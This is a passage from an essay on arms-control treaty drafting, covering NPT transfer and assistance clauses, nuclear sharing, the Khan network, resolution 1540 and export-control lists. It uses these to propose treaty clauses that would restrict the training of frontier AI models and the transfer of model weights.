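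"Manufacture" was harder to define. The Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared it to a ladder with many rungs and asked at which rung the treaty should stop states. A ban on only the last step would come too late, but nobody could police the early thoughts of politicians and scientists. The Soviet draft had also barred states from preparing to manufacture weapons, but the final text omits preparation. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that a prototype would count as manufacture, as would components useful only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not, if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected it. A state can therefore complete most of the steps towards a weapon without breaking the treaty. "Otherwise acquire" covers other ways of getting a weapon, such as buying or stealing a finished bomb.

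The negotiators also had to decide whether the ban should cover nuclear explosives intended for peaceful uses. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, and Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to build devices for such work. Most delegations accepted the American argument that the technology was the same as for weapons, so both articles cover "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. India never joined the treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a device that it described as peaceful.

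The last phrase, "assist, encourage, or induce", adapts language from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. "Assist" on its own would probably cover parts, designs and training. The other two verbs extend the article to a government that supplies none of these but pays or presses another to build a bomb.

### Who may help whom

The ban on transferring weapons covers every recipient, but Article I's ban on assistance covers only help from nuclear-weapon states to non-nuclear-weapon states. Shaker works through the four possible combinations of giver and recipient. In each case below, the giver is a party to the treaty.

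| Giver | Receiver | Help in making nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon state | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Article I forbids it, whether or not the receiver has joined |
| Nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear-weapon state | Allowed, although neither may give the other a finished weapon |
| Non-nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear-weapon state | Allowed |
| Non-nuclear-weapon state | Non-nuclear-weapon state | A receiver that has joined breaks Article II; if it has not joined, neither article expressly forbids the help |

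The 1967 cut-off date strengthens the first ban. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, however many bombs they have, so the five recognised powers may not help them build more. The ban's weak point is the meaning of "assistance", since almost any nuclear cooperation could help a weapons programme. Governments have mostly treated IAEA safeguards as a sign that the cooperation is peaceful.

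Help between nuclear-weapon states was allowed deliberately because the United States wanted to keep helping Britain design warheads. India complained that such help could bring a less advanced nuclear power up to the level of a more advanced one. Non-nuclear states may also lawfully help nuclear ones, for example by selling them uranium for bombs. Canada refused such sales as a matter of policy. The Latin American parties to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a 1967 regional ban, cannot sell uranium for bombs because they have promised not to take part in anyone's production of nuclear weapons.

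The serious gap is in the last row of the table. A non-nuclear party could help a country outside the treaty build a bomb without violating the wording of either article. Both 1965 drafts had barred non-nuclear states from giving such help, but the 1967 text did not. Within weeks, on 26 September 1967, Egypt proposed extending the words "assist, encourage, or induce" to non-nuclear parties. Its delegate argued that a party with aggressive designs might help an outsider get the bomb and then claim to have kept to the letter of the treaty. The British writer Elizabeth Young thought he had Israel or South Africa in mind.

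The superpowers refused the amendment, arguing that everyone would presume a non-nuclear state giving such help was seeking weapons for itself, and would treat the help as a violation. They also relied on Article III, which requires safeguards on certain nuclear exports. Canada called the loophole theoretical.

Neither reason is convincing. A state might help an outsider for money or out of hostility to a common enemy, without wanting a bomb of its own. The American scholar Mason Willrich pointed out that Article III's export rule covers only supplies for "peaceful purposes", so a state that openly supplied uranium for a weapon could claim that the rule did not apply. Young added that a government that had decided to build nuclear weapons might hire foreign help and leave the treaty at the last moment. Washington had told its allies that the treaty deals with what it prohibits, "not with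 what is permitted". Shaker called the loophole dangerous and wanted the parties to amend the treaty. He was defending his own delegation's amendment, but Willrich had no such stake and thought the refusal was hard to justify.

General international law does not fill the gap either. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for knowingly helping another commit a wrongful act. But a country that never joined the treaty does nothing wrongful in this sense when it builds a bomb, so a state that helps it is not responsible under those articles. In the 1970s and 1980s Pakistan, which was outside the treaty, bought equipment for its uranium centrifuges from companies in West Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands, which were all non-nuclear parties to the treaty. Egypt's amendment would have made it easier to accuse those governments of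 helping Pakistan if they knew of the sales and allowed them.

### Nuclear sharing and the cost of ambiguity

The compromise of 1966 left one dispute unsettled. The United States stations nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Americans guard the weapons in peacetime, but allied crews train to use them and, under NATO policy, may use them in war. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, Hood (2025) applies the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties to assess whether the treaty allows this practice.

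NATO governments argue that nothing has been transferred unless control has passed. One dictionary definition of "transfer", to make over the possession or control of something, supports them. In a written interpretation sent to the Soviet Union on 28 April 1967, the United States stated that stationing weapons on allied territory involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty would no longer apply. Moscow did not object, and a state that stays silent when it ought to protest may lose the right to do so later. India complained in 1967 that the draft did not deal with stationing or with the training of foreign troops, which suggests that it too thought the text allowed them. The same reading would also have favoured the Soviet Union. An American official conceded to the Senate that the treaty would not stop Moscow from placing nuclear weapons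 in Cuba if it kept control of them.

Opponents rely on another dictionary meaning of "transfer", to convey something from one place to another. They can also argue that Article I mentions control separately, so "transfer" should mean more than handing over control. The negotiating history also helps them, because an interpretation given during negotiations counts only if it reveals what all the negotiators understood, and the United States did not share its interpretation with all of them. Shaker reports that the Soviets and key members of the Geneva conference saw it. Hood replies that showing it to key members was not enough. The United States published the interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of it.

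Nicholas Katzenbach, the American under secretary of state, wrote in April 1968 that the Soviet Union had been unwilling to endorse NATO's arrangements and "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". He also wrote that American officials had warned Moscow of a very serious problem if it officially opposed those interpretations. The Soviet silence therefore looks more like a political bargain than agreement about what the words meant.

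Hood concludes that nobody can determine from Articles I and II whether stationing, training and joint planning are lawful. But she thinks the treaty forbids handing weapons to allied crews in wartime. The treaty has no exception for war, and it lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. That right to leave would be odd if the treaty lapsed automatically when fighting began. This textual argument is strong, but her other evidence is weaker. She cites a 1985 declaration in which the parties spoke of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances", but that phrase describes their aim rather than the scope of their duties. She also counts the negotiating record as support, although by her own account the full conference never discussed wartime transfers.

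Because Articles I and II give no clear answer, Hood turns to Article VI, which requires the parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. She argues that, after more than half a century, a duty to make progress now rules out nuclear sharing. The argument is stronger against a new arrangement than an old one, because a state that starts to share weapons is moving away from disarmament. But Article VI does not mention sharing, and a state that accepts Hood's argument would have to apply it to much else that the nuclear powers do with their arsenals.

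Ten review conferences have failed to settle the matter. In 1995 the Philippines challenged the Netherlands to say whether it was a nuclear or a non-nuclear-weapon state. According to Selezneva, Russia had muted its criticism while its own weapons were stationed in allied countries. At the 2015 conference, it called NATO's practice a "blatant violation". In March 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. He said the Americans had done the same for decades, and that Russia would act "without violating our obligations".

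The superpowers would probably not have agreed on a clearer text in 1967. But the ambiguity rested on an understanding between two governments, and many of the states that signed did not share it. The understanding also had no limits. An exemption restricted to named host countries, or to arrangements that existed by a fixed date, would have excluded Belarus. The superpowers included an exemption for existing arrangements in the 1991 START I treaty, which cut their long-range nuclear forces. The treaty barred obligations to third states that conflicted with it, but expressly exempted patterns of cooperation that existed when they signed. This protected American missile sales to Britain without exempting new arrangements. Drafters can also ban stationing explicitly, as the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does, although none of NATO's host countries has joined it.

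### Clauses that name anyone, and clauses against circumvention

The Biological Weapons Convention reused the nuclear wording four years later and closed most of its gaps. Article III binds every party, because the convention has no privileged class. It bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", and forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire the weapons, so it covers help to countries outside the convention. But the assistance clause does not mention individuals or private groups. A government that gave an armed group a culture of anthrax would break the transfer ban, but the assistance clause would not clearly apply if the government only taught the group how to grow its own.

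The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the best clause of the three. Under Article I, parties may not transfer chemical weapons to "anyone", or assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to engage in an activity that the convention prohibits to a party. An armed group or outside state has not promised to give up chemical weapons, so a ban on helping others to break the treaty would not cover help given to them. The drafters avoided this problem by banning help with any activity that would be prohibited to a party, whoever carries it out. The clause covers help with using chemical weapons and with military preparations to use them, as well as with acquiring them.

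In Article XII of SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear forces, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The Soviet Union had wanted a specific ban on transfers, mainly to stop the United States from giving cruise missiles to its European allies. The United States refused but accepted this general promise. It then assured NATO that the promise added nothing to the duty that every party to a treaty already has, and that existing cooperation would continue. The treaty never entered into force, so nobody tested the clause.

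If the American account was right, Article XII was worth little. But a general clause can do somewhat more than restate good faith. It gives the other side a named provision to cite when someone finds a way around the limits that the drafters did not foresee, and it lets the parties argue about the effect of an act instead of the definition of a word. For example, a party whose limits apply to its own missiles would be circumventing them if it placed the surplus with an ally while its own officers kept the launch codes.

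A general clause against circumvention would not have repaired Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A non-nuclear party that helps an outsider build a bomb damages the treaty's purpose, but it does not circumvent its own promise, because it still has no bomb. A general clause is also weak where the negotiators discussed a specific ban and rejected it, because the other side can cite the record of that rejection. Drafters should therefore write the specific bans first and keep the general clause for what they cannot foresee.

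### Two versions for AI

Suppose that an agreement forbids its parties to train AI models above a certain amount of compute, and calls any model above that limit a restricted model. A clause that names states might read:

> Each party undertakes never to transfer the weights of a restricted model, or control over them, directly or indirectly, to any other state, and never to assist, encourage or induce any other state to train or acquire one.

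The second version replaces "any other state" with "anyone" in both places. Neither version divides the parties into classes, so both would stop two leading AI powers from helping each other exceed the limit.

| What a party's government does | Clause naming states | Clause naming anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gives restricted weights to an ally's defence ministry | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Gives them to a private company in a country outside the agreement | Allowed, unless the company is a conduit for a government | Forbidden |
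| Lends public computers to a foreign start-up for a run above the limit | Allowed, unless a government is behind the start-up | Forbidden |
| Pays one of its own companies to do such a run | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Gives sealed weights to the agreement's inspectors | Allowed, if they work for an international body | Forbidden, unless there is an exception |
| Does nothing while a company sells weights abroad | Not covered | Not covered |

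The choice of wording matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because private companies train the leading AI models. A clause that bans help only to states would leave governments free to help the developers most likely to exceed the limit. But a clause that covers anyone also covers international bodies, a problem the nuclear negotiators met too. The phrase "any recipient whatsoever" was so wide that even the IAEA could not own nuclear explosives for peaceful use. An AI agreement with the wider clause would likewise need an express exception before inspectors could hold a copy of the weights.

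The wider clause's ban on assistance needs limits too. In a loose sense, a government assists someone whenever it funds a university course in machine learning or lets a chip leave the country. The drafters could borrow the chemical convention's test and forbid help only with training that the agreement would not allow a party to do itself. They could also limit the ban to cases where the government knows, or has good reason to suspect, what the help is for. If the ban covered only cases of actual knowledge, a government could avoid it by not asking.

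Drafters should also define control, which the nuclear negotiators left open. A developer may store its weights in a data centre in an allied country, much as the United States stores nuclear bombs in allied countries. The American definition of 1966 suits this case because it covered the ability to fire a weapon as well as the right to do so. If the host government's technicians can copy or run the model, the host has control of it regardless of the contract's terms. If the host can only switch the computers off, its position is closer to that of a country that can veto a launch. Unlike a bomb, a model can be copied while the original stays in place, so the agreement must also define what counts as a transfer.

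Neither version covers the last row of the table, because changing the recipient from "any other state" to "anyone" does not change who made the promise.

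## Make governments answer for companies and individuals

To stop a company from selling model weights abroad, a treaty has to require some government to prevent the sale. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles placed many duties on Germany, but almost all applied only inside its borders, and German companies soon moved their work abroad.

### German submarines and guns after Versailles

Article 191 of the Treaty of Versailles forbade building or acquiring submarines "in Germany", even for commercial purposes. In July 1922 three German shipyards, one of them owned by the arms maker Krupp, used money from the German navy to found a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). Its staff worked in Kiel until 1925, when the company opened its office in The Hague. IvS designed submarines that foreign yards built for foreign navies, including two built in Rotterdam for Turkey. A small one built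 at a Finnish yard became the prototype of the Type II, the first submarine Germany built when it openly rearmed in 1935.

The words "in Germany" did not cover a hull built in Rotterdam or Finland, and it was doubtful whether drawing plans in Kiel counted as construction. The Netherlands and Finland were not parties to the treaty, so they had no duty to intervene. Only Article 179 dealt with Germans abroad, and it required Germany to stop its nationals from leaving to join or train foreign armed forces. That might have covered IvS employees who instructed foreign crews, but not those who designed the boats.

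Krupp did much the same with artillery. Article 168 confined German arms production to factories that the Allies had approved, and Article 170 banned trade in war material, which did not include patents. In the early 1920s Krupp passed patents and designs to the Swedish arms maker Bofors, took a large minority stake in it, and had its own engineers continue their work there. Sweden had been neutral in the war and had no obligations to the Allies. It restricted foreign ownership of arms makers in the 1930s for its own reasons, and Krupp sold its shares.

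The navy's part is harder to excuse, because the German state had made the promise and was paying to evade it. But Article 191 did not forbid the government from buying designs and experience abroad, so anyone accusing Germany of a violation would have had to rely largely on the principle of good faith. The Allies could have closed the gap by banning Germany from developing submarines anywhere and requiring it to stop its companies and nationals from doing so.

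### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European uranium enrichment company Urenco, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He ran Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which ordered 10,000 centrifuges. Khan's associates spread the work among private companies in several countries, some of which may not have known what they were making.

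In October 2003 the German owner of a cargo ship, the *BBC China*, agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound from Malaysia to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. The table shows what the Non-Proliferation Treaty required of each state involved.

| Link in the chain | State | Duty under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Khan supplies designs and sample centrifuges | Pakistan | None, because it never joined |
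| B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, places orders and ships goods through Dubai | United Arab Emirates | No express duty over brokers or goods in transit |
| Scomi Precision Engineering machines the parts | Malaysia | Not to provide specially designed nuclear equipment without safeguards; companies not mentioned |
| The Swiss engineer Urs Tinner oversees the work in Malaysia | Switzerland | No express duty over nationals abroad |
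| Workshops supply electrical components | Turkey | As for Malaysia |
| An engineering firm builds pipework to feed gas through the centrifuges | South Africa | As for Malaysia |
| The government orders the plant | Libya | Not to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, which it broke |

Most countries that export nuclear equipment read the safeguards rule in Article III as covering their companies' sales, and require licenses for them. But the article doesn't require governments to pass export control laws, so what happened to each supplier in Khan's network depended on where he had worked. South Africa convicted two men under its law on weapons of mass destruction, and Swiss and German courts convicted others. Malaysia had no export law covering the parts Scomi made, and its police accepted the company's explanation that it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia held Tahir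 without trial until 2008, and Pakistan's president pardoned Khan.

### Duties to pass and enforce laws

If the nuclear treaty had contained something like Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, it would have filled several of the empty places in the table. Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons within its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". Jurisdiction covers places where a state has legal authority, such as its ships, and control covers places it holds in fact, such as occupied land, whoever owns them.

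A state can prohibit conduct by passing a law, but to prevent it, the state must find and stop the people who engage in it. Japan passed a law to implement the Biological Weapons Convention in 1982, yet the cult Aum Shinrikyo grew botulinum and anthrax in the early 1990s without the police discovering it. When the cult moved on to chemical weapons, making the nerve agent sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan, which had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but had not ratified it. Parliament banned sarin within weeks of the cult's attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

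Drafters should also set a deadline for passing the law. The International Court of Justice held in 2007, in a case about the Genocide Convention, that a duty to prevent requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, and that the state breaches the duty only if the forbidden act takes place. A government with only that duty could go years without passing a law and be in breach only after a disaster. If the treaty also requires legislation within, say, six months, a government that misses the deadline is in breach the next day, and outsiders can check by reading its statutes.

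SIPRI's *Appendix 11A* points out that Article IV is less detailed than Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article VII requires each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to a state, to enact criminal penalties, and to extend those penalties to its own nationals anywhere in the world. Under a rule like this, Switzerland would have had to make Tinner's work in Malaysia a crime, and Malaysia would have had to ban Scomi's work.

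But the rule on conduct abroad covers only "natural persons". Applied to IvS, it would have criminalized the work of the German engineers in The Hague but left the company to Dutch law. Some countries go further than the rule requires, such as Britain, whose Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 applies abroad to companies incorporated in the United Kingdom as well as to British nationals. Even the British law does not cover a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate company under foreign law. A rule based on nationality also does not cover a foreigner who learns a skill in one country and takes it to another, as Khan did.

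### Responsibility for private activity in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further by making states responsible for what their companies do. The Soviet Union had proposed in 1962 that only states should operate in space. The United States, where a private company was about to launch the first commercial communications satellite, refused. The compromise, which became Article VI, makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

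If a company's activity breaks the treaty, its state is responsible, even if the government took reasonable care to prevent it. Governments therefore have a strong reason to license launches and monitor what companies do afterward.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not define "national activities" or explain which state is the "appropriate" one to authorise and supervise a company. In January 2018 an Indian rocket carried four tiny satellites into orbit for Swarm Technologies. The US Federal Communications Commission had refused to authorise them because it feared that other operators could not track objects so small. It later settled with Swarm for $900,000. The United States was fairly clearly responsible, since Swarm was an American company operating from the United States. Responsibility would have been much less clear if Swarm had been a Luxembourg company with American managers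 and Chinese investors.

### Security Council resolution 1540

These clauses bind only states that join the treaty. The Security Council avoided that limit on 28 April 2004, six months after the seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts, by adopting resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Decisions under that chapter bind every UN member, including Pakistan, India and Israel.

The resolution, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *United Nations Security Council* (2026), forbids states to support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against anyone who makes, acquires, transports or transfers such weapons, and against accomplices and financiers. They must also secure related materials and control exports, brokering, transit and trans-shipment. This list closely matches what Khan's suppliers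 had done. Tahir, for example, brokered orders and trans-shipped goods through Dubai.

A footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned. The ban on support therefore does not cover help for another government's programme. A company that builds weapons on its government's lawful orders is also outside the ban on non-state actors, although the duty to control exports still applies.

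By November 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had filed the required report on their measures, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The other eight still had not reported, more than two decades after the six-month deadline. Only 39 states had ever submitted a voluntary action plan. By June 2026, 157 had named an official as a point of contact, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

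These figures measure how many governments file reports, and a country can file one without having an effective law. UNODA's figure for South-East Asia is more useful because it counts legislation. Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the regional association, have enacted export control laws. One of them, Malaysia, passed an act in 2010 that covers brokering and transit. Outside the region, the United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007. American pressure contributed to both laws, so they can't be attributed to the resolution alone.

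The 1540 Committee has little power to speed up the rest. It can't impose penalties, and the resolution doesn't define "appropriate" or "effective" laws. The committee approved its first technical guide to export controls, which is voluntary, only in September 2025. In March 2026 its expert group had six members instead of nine, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Some governments want to comply but lack the means. In June 2025 the committee had 33 requests from 24 states for help from other countries or organisations. It will review implementation worldwide in 2027.

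Many governments objected to the way the Security Council made these rules. Its binding decisions had traditionally dealt with particular conflicts. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, traces the move to general rules to resolution 1373 of 2001, which required all states to combat terrorism. The five permanent members, all nuclear powers, negotiated the draft of resolution 1540 among themselves before the rest of the Council saw it. More than a third of the UN's members spoke in the open debate that followed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Pakistan told the Security Council it shared the general view that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". India would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed.

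The sponsors replied that the resolution filled a gap in international law. A treaty would have taken years and left out the countries that mattered most. The sponsors revised the draft three times, and the final text provides that nothing in it alters the parties' rights and obligations under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. Pakistan then voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously. The objection still matters in practice, because a parliament that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to spend money enforcing it.

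An AI agreement could follow the same route. If the United States and China agreed on training limits, they could ask the Council to require every state to ban private developers by law from exceeding them. They would need nine votes, no veto from Britain, France or Russia, and a finding that training beyond those limits threatens international peace. They would also face a stronger version of the 2004 complaint, since the two countries with the most advanced models would be making rules for everyone else.

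### Corporate groups and ownership tests

A government that wants to control AI developers has to decide which companies to treat as one. A developer might keep its researchers in one company, its computers in another and its model in a third, often for tax reasons. American law has three tests for when to treat separate companies as one.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier AI, defines an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. The law's heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous year. A rich company therefore cannot escape those duties by training its models in a subsidiary that earns nothing. But the law uses affiliates only to add up revenue, and a well-funded independent start-up with few sales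 falls below the threshold.

The US Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule restricts exports to foreign companies based on who owns them. The department lists foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence, and it used to treat an unlisted subsidiary as a separate company. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the department wanted to stop listed companies from operating through "legally distinct" affiliates. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the department adds their stakes together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent are enough. But the rule doesn't cover a company in which a listed company holds only 49 per cent, even if it also holds most of the board seats.

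The department published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November, after China agreed to suspend restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 the department extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Washington could suspend the rule in a deal with China because it was domestic law, whereas a party to a treaty could not suspend such a rule alone unless the treaty allowed it.

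The department's new rule on rented computing applies where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers access provided through an intermediary "to or for" such a company. The table shows how each test applies to a restricted Chinese developer that works abroad.

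| What the developer does | Control | 50 per cent ownership | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains through a wholly owned subsidiary | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Holds 30 per cent of a foreign-based joint venture, with 20 per cent held by another listed company; neither has control | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Holds 40 per cent of a company and appoints its board | Covered | Not covered | Depends on the meaning of "parent" |
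| Pays an independent contractor to train a model for it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the contractor obtains the computing for the developer |
| Loses staff who found their own company abroad | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

No test covers every row, because each test is based on who owns or runs a company. An AI treaty should focus more on who runs the training.

### A duty that follows control of the training run

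A clause built on that idea might read:

> 1. Each party shall prohibit and prevent the training of restricted models in any place under its jurisdiction or control, and anywhere else if it is responsible for the training run.
> 2. A person controls a training run if that person, alone or with others, can start it or decide how it proceeds, or is entitled to the resulting weights. It does not matter who owns the computers, who employs the staff or where a company is incorporated.
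> 3. A party is responsible for a training run if a person who controls it is a national or resident of that party, or directs the run from its territory. If several parties are responsible, each remains so until they agree in writing which of them will supervise the run.
> 4. Within 180 days, each party shall make it a crime for natural and legal persons to carry out, order or knowingly assist the training of a restricted model.

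Suppose an American developer owns an Irish company that trains a model in Norway on instructions from San Francisco, and all three countries are parties to the agreement. Norway has a duty because the computers are there, and the United States has one because someone directs the run from its territory. Ireland has none unless the Irish company's own managers or residents of Ireland control the run. In a joint venture, every partner that shares in deciding how to train the model has control, whatever its shareholding. A customer that hires a contractor to train a model also has control if the contract entitles the customer to the weights.

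The definition of control leaves out the power to stop a run because an electricity company also has that power. The overlap in the third paragraph is deliberate, so that no party can decline to act by claiming that another was better placed. The Outer Space Treaty leaves room for that claim because it assigns supervision to the "appropriate" state. The drafters could also require authorisation and continuing supervision for large runs that stay within the limit.

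Employees who leave are harder to deal with. If they start a company that trains a restricted model, the country they live in is responsible. But if an Indian engineer leaves an American laboratory for a country outside the agreement, the clause does not make the United States responsible for her, and it makes India responsible only if India has joined. The parties could require laboratories to put sensitive staff under obligations that outlast their jobs. Congress did something similar in 2022, when it barred many former intelligence employees from working for foreign governments for 30 months. A longer or broader ban would restrict people who had done nothing wrong, and much of what they know is published anyway.

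Criminal law also needs more precise wording than a treaty. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Two governments can argue about where such research begins, but a researcher who faces prison needs to know in advance. The proposal also presumes that an unauthorised training run above the limits has a forbidden aim. This presumption would be still harder to copy into a criminal code, because in most legal systems the prosecution has to prove intent. Parliaments would do better to make the unauthorised run itself the offence.

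Governments may also resent another state's authority over companies on their soil. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. One subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, cited his order as a reason not to deliver equipment. A court in The Hague told it to deliver, holding that the United States had no jurisdiction over a Dutch company in such a case. Between parties to the agreement, the clause would remove much of this conflict, because each would have accepted the others' authority in advance. It would not bind a country outside the agreement, where a local company could train a restricted model with its own staff on chips bought from a party.

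## Control supplies to countries outside the treaty

A country that stays outside an arms control treaty can usually still buy from the countries inside it. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had contained only Articles I and II, a party could have sold an outsider a reactor, the uranium to run it and a plant for extracting plutonium from the used fuel, as long as the stated purpose was electricity. The outsider could then have built a bomb on its own. Sokolski recounts in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us* that the Irish foreign minister warned of this while promoting his country's resolutions. The minister said that power reactors produce weapons-usable plutonium as a by-product, and that a government with such a reactor would find it hard to resist pressure at home to build nuclear weapons.

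But many governments wanted reactors, and Article IV of the treaty promises the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The negotiators therefore allowed the trade but attached a condition.

### Article III.2, phrase by phrase

Under Article III.2, a party may supply nuclear material and certain equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards, meaning that the IAEA accounts for and inspects nuclear material.

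| Phrase | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Each State Party" | Nuclear and non-nuclear suppliers alike | Suppliers outside the treaty |
| "source or special fissionable material" | Natural uranium and thorium; plutonium and enriched uranium | Tritium, a gas that makes warheads more powerful |
| "especially designed or prepared" | Equipment and material made for nuclear work | Ordinary machines that can make such equipment |
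| "to any non-nuclear-weapon State" | Buyers inside and outside the treaty | The five recognised nuclear powers |
| "for peaceful purposes" | Civil trade | On a literal reading, sales openly meant for weapons |
| "subject to the safeguards" | The material supplied, and whatever the supplied equipment processes or produces | The buyer's other plants |

The treaty doesn't define "especially designed or prepared", but whether an item qualifies depends on what it was made for. A centrifuge rotor qualifies, but the machine tool that shaped it may not, since it could also make car parts. Shaker read the phrase narrowly, as covering items such as ceramic barriers for enrichment plants, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. On that reading, nobody has to track every pump and valve that a country imports, but a patient buyer can import machine tools and make the sensitive equipment at home.

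The last phrase in the table had a perverse effect. A non-nuclear state that joined the treaty had to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors, while one that stayed out had to accept inspection only of what it imported. By mid-1979, according to Shaker, the IAEA was applying safeguards in eleven countries that had substantial nuclear programmes but were outside the treaty. Four of them also ran plants that no inspector visited, and in India, Israel and South Africa those plants could produce significant amounts of weapons-usable material.

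Suppliers also ignored Article III.2 when it was inconvenient. After the treaty took effect, the United States kept sending nuclear material to West European countries that had not yet joined it or accepted IAEA safeguards. American officials admitted in 1972 that this broke the article, but they did not stop the shipments immediately because the Europeans were negotiating a safeguards agreement in good faith.

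### The trigger list

Exporters needed a shared definition of "especially designed or prepared". If one government counted a pump as nuclear equipment and another didn't, the buyer would go to the second. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier governments met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. Exporting anything on it "triggers" safeguards, so it became known as the trigger list.

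The Zangger Committee (2026) sets three conditions for sales to countries outside the treaty. The buyer must not divert the material to nuclear explosives, it must accept IAEA safeguards, and it must not re-export the goods to another country outside the treaty unless that country accepts safeguards too. These conditions are not legally binding between the members, but each government declared that it would apply them through its own export laws, which do bind its companies.

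The members call additions to the list "clarifications", because in theory they are only interpreting the treaty. This lets them add items without amending the treaty, which would require the approval of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that has joined. Even so, they have tended to add items in response to events. The committee added detail on centrifuges in 1984, after Pakistan had spent years buying centrifuge components in Europe. It listed equipment for electromagnetic enrichment in 1994, three years after inspectors found that Iraq had been using the method.

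The committee has also narrowed some entries. Since November 2025, the list has covered heavy water and deuterium only when they are for use in a nuclear reactor. Deuterium is a form of hydrogen with many industrial uses. The change exempts ordinary trade but makes the control depend on what the buyer says the material is for.

### Repairs after India and Iraq

India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries to use their supplies only for peaceful purposes, and maintained that it had kept this promise. The trigger list would not have prevented this, since the sales dated from the 1950s.

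Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London the following year, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). They needed a new group because France had not joined the treaty, so it was not in the Zangger Committee. The National Security Archive (2014) found from declassified records that France made the group possible, but also pushed its rules towards the minimum that every member would accept. Under the guidelines published in 1978, a buyer's government had to promise not to use the supplies for any nuclear explosive, which removed India's excuse. The guidelines still did not require a buyer to open its whole nuclear programme to inspection.

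After that the group did little until Iraq exposed another gap. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, but it secretly bought goods that were not on any nuclear list and used them to build equipment that was listed. A West German company, for instance, sold it flow-forming machines, which can shape tubes for rockets or centrifuges. The group's history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), describes the episode without naming Iraq.

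In 1992, the suppliers met in Warsaw and adopted a second list, which covers dual-use goods (those with both nuclear and ordinary uses). They also agreed to tell one another when they refused to sell such goods. A member that receives a similar order must consult the government that refused before approving it, so a buyer can't simply try the next country.

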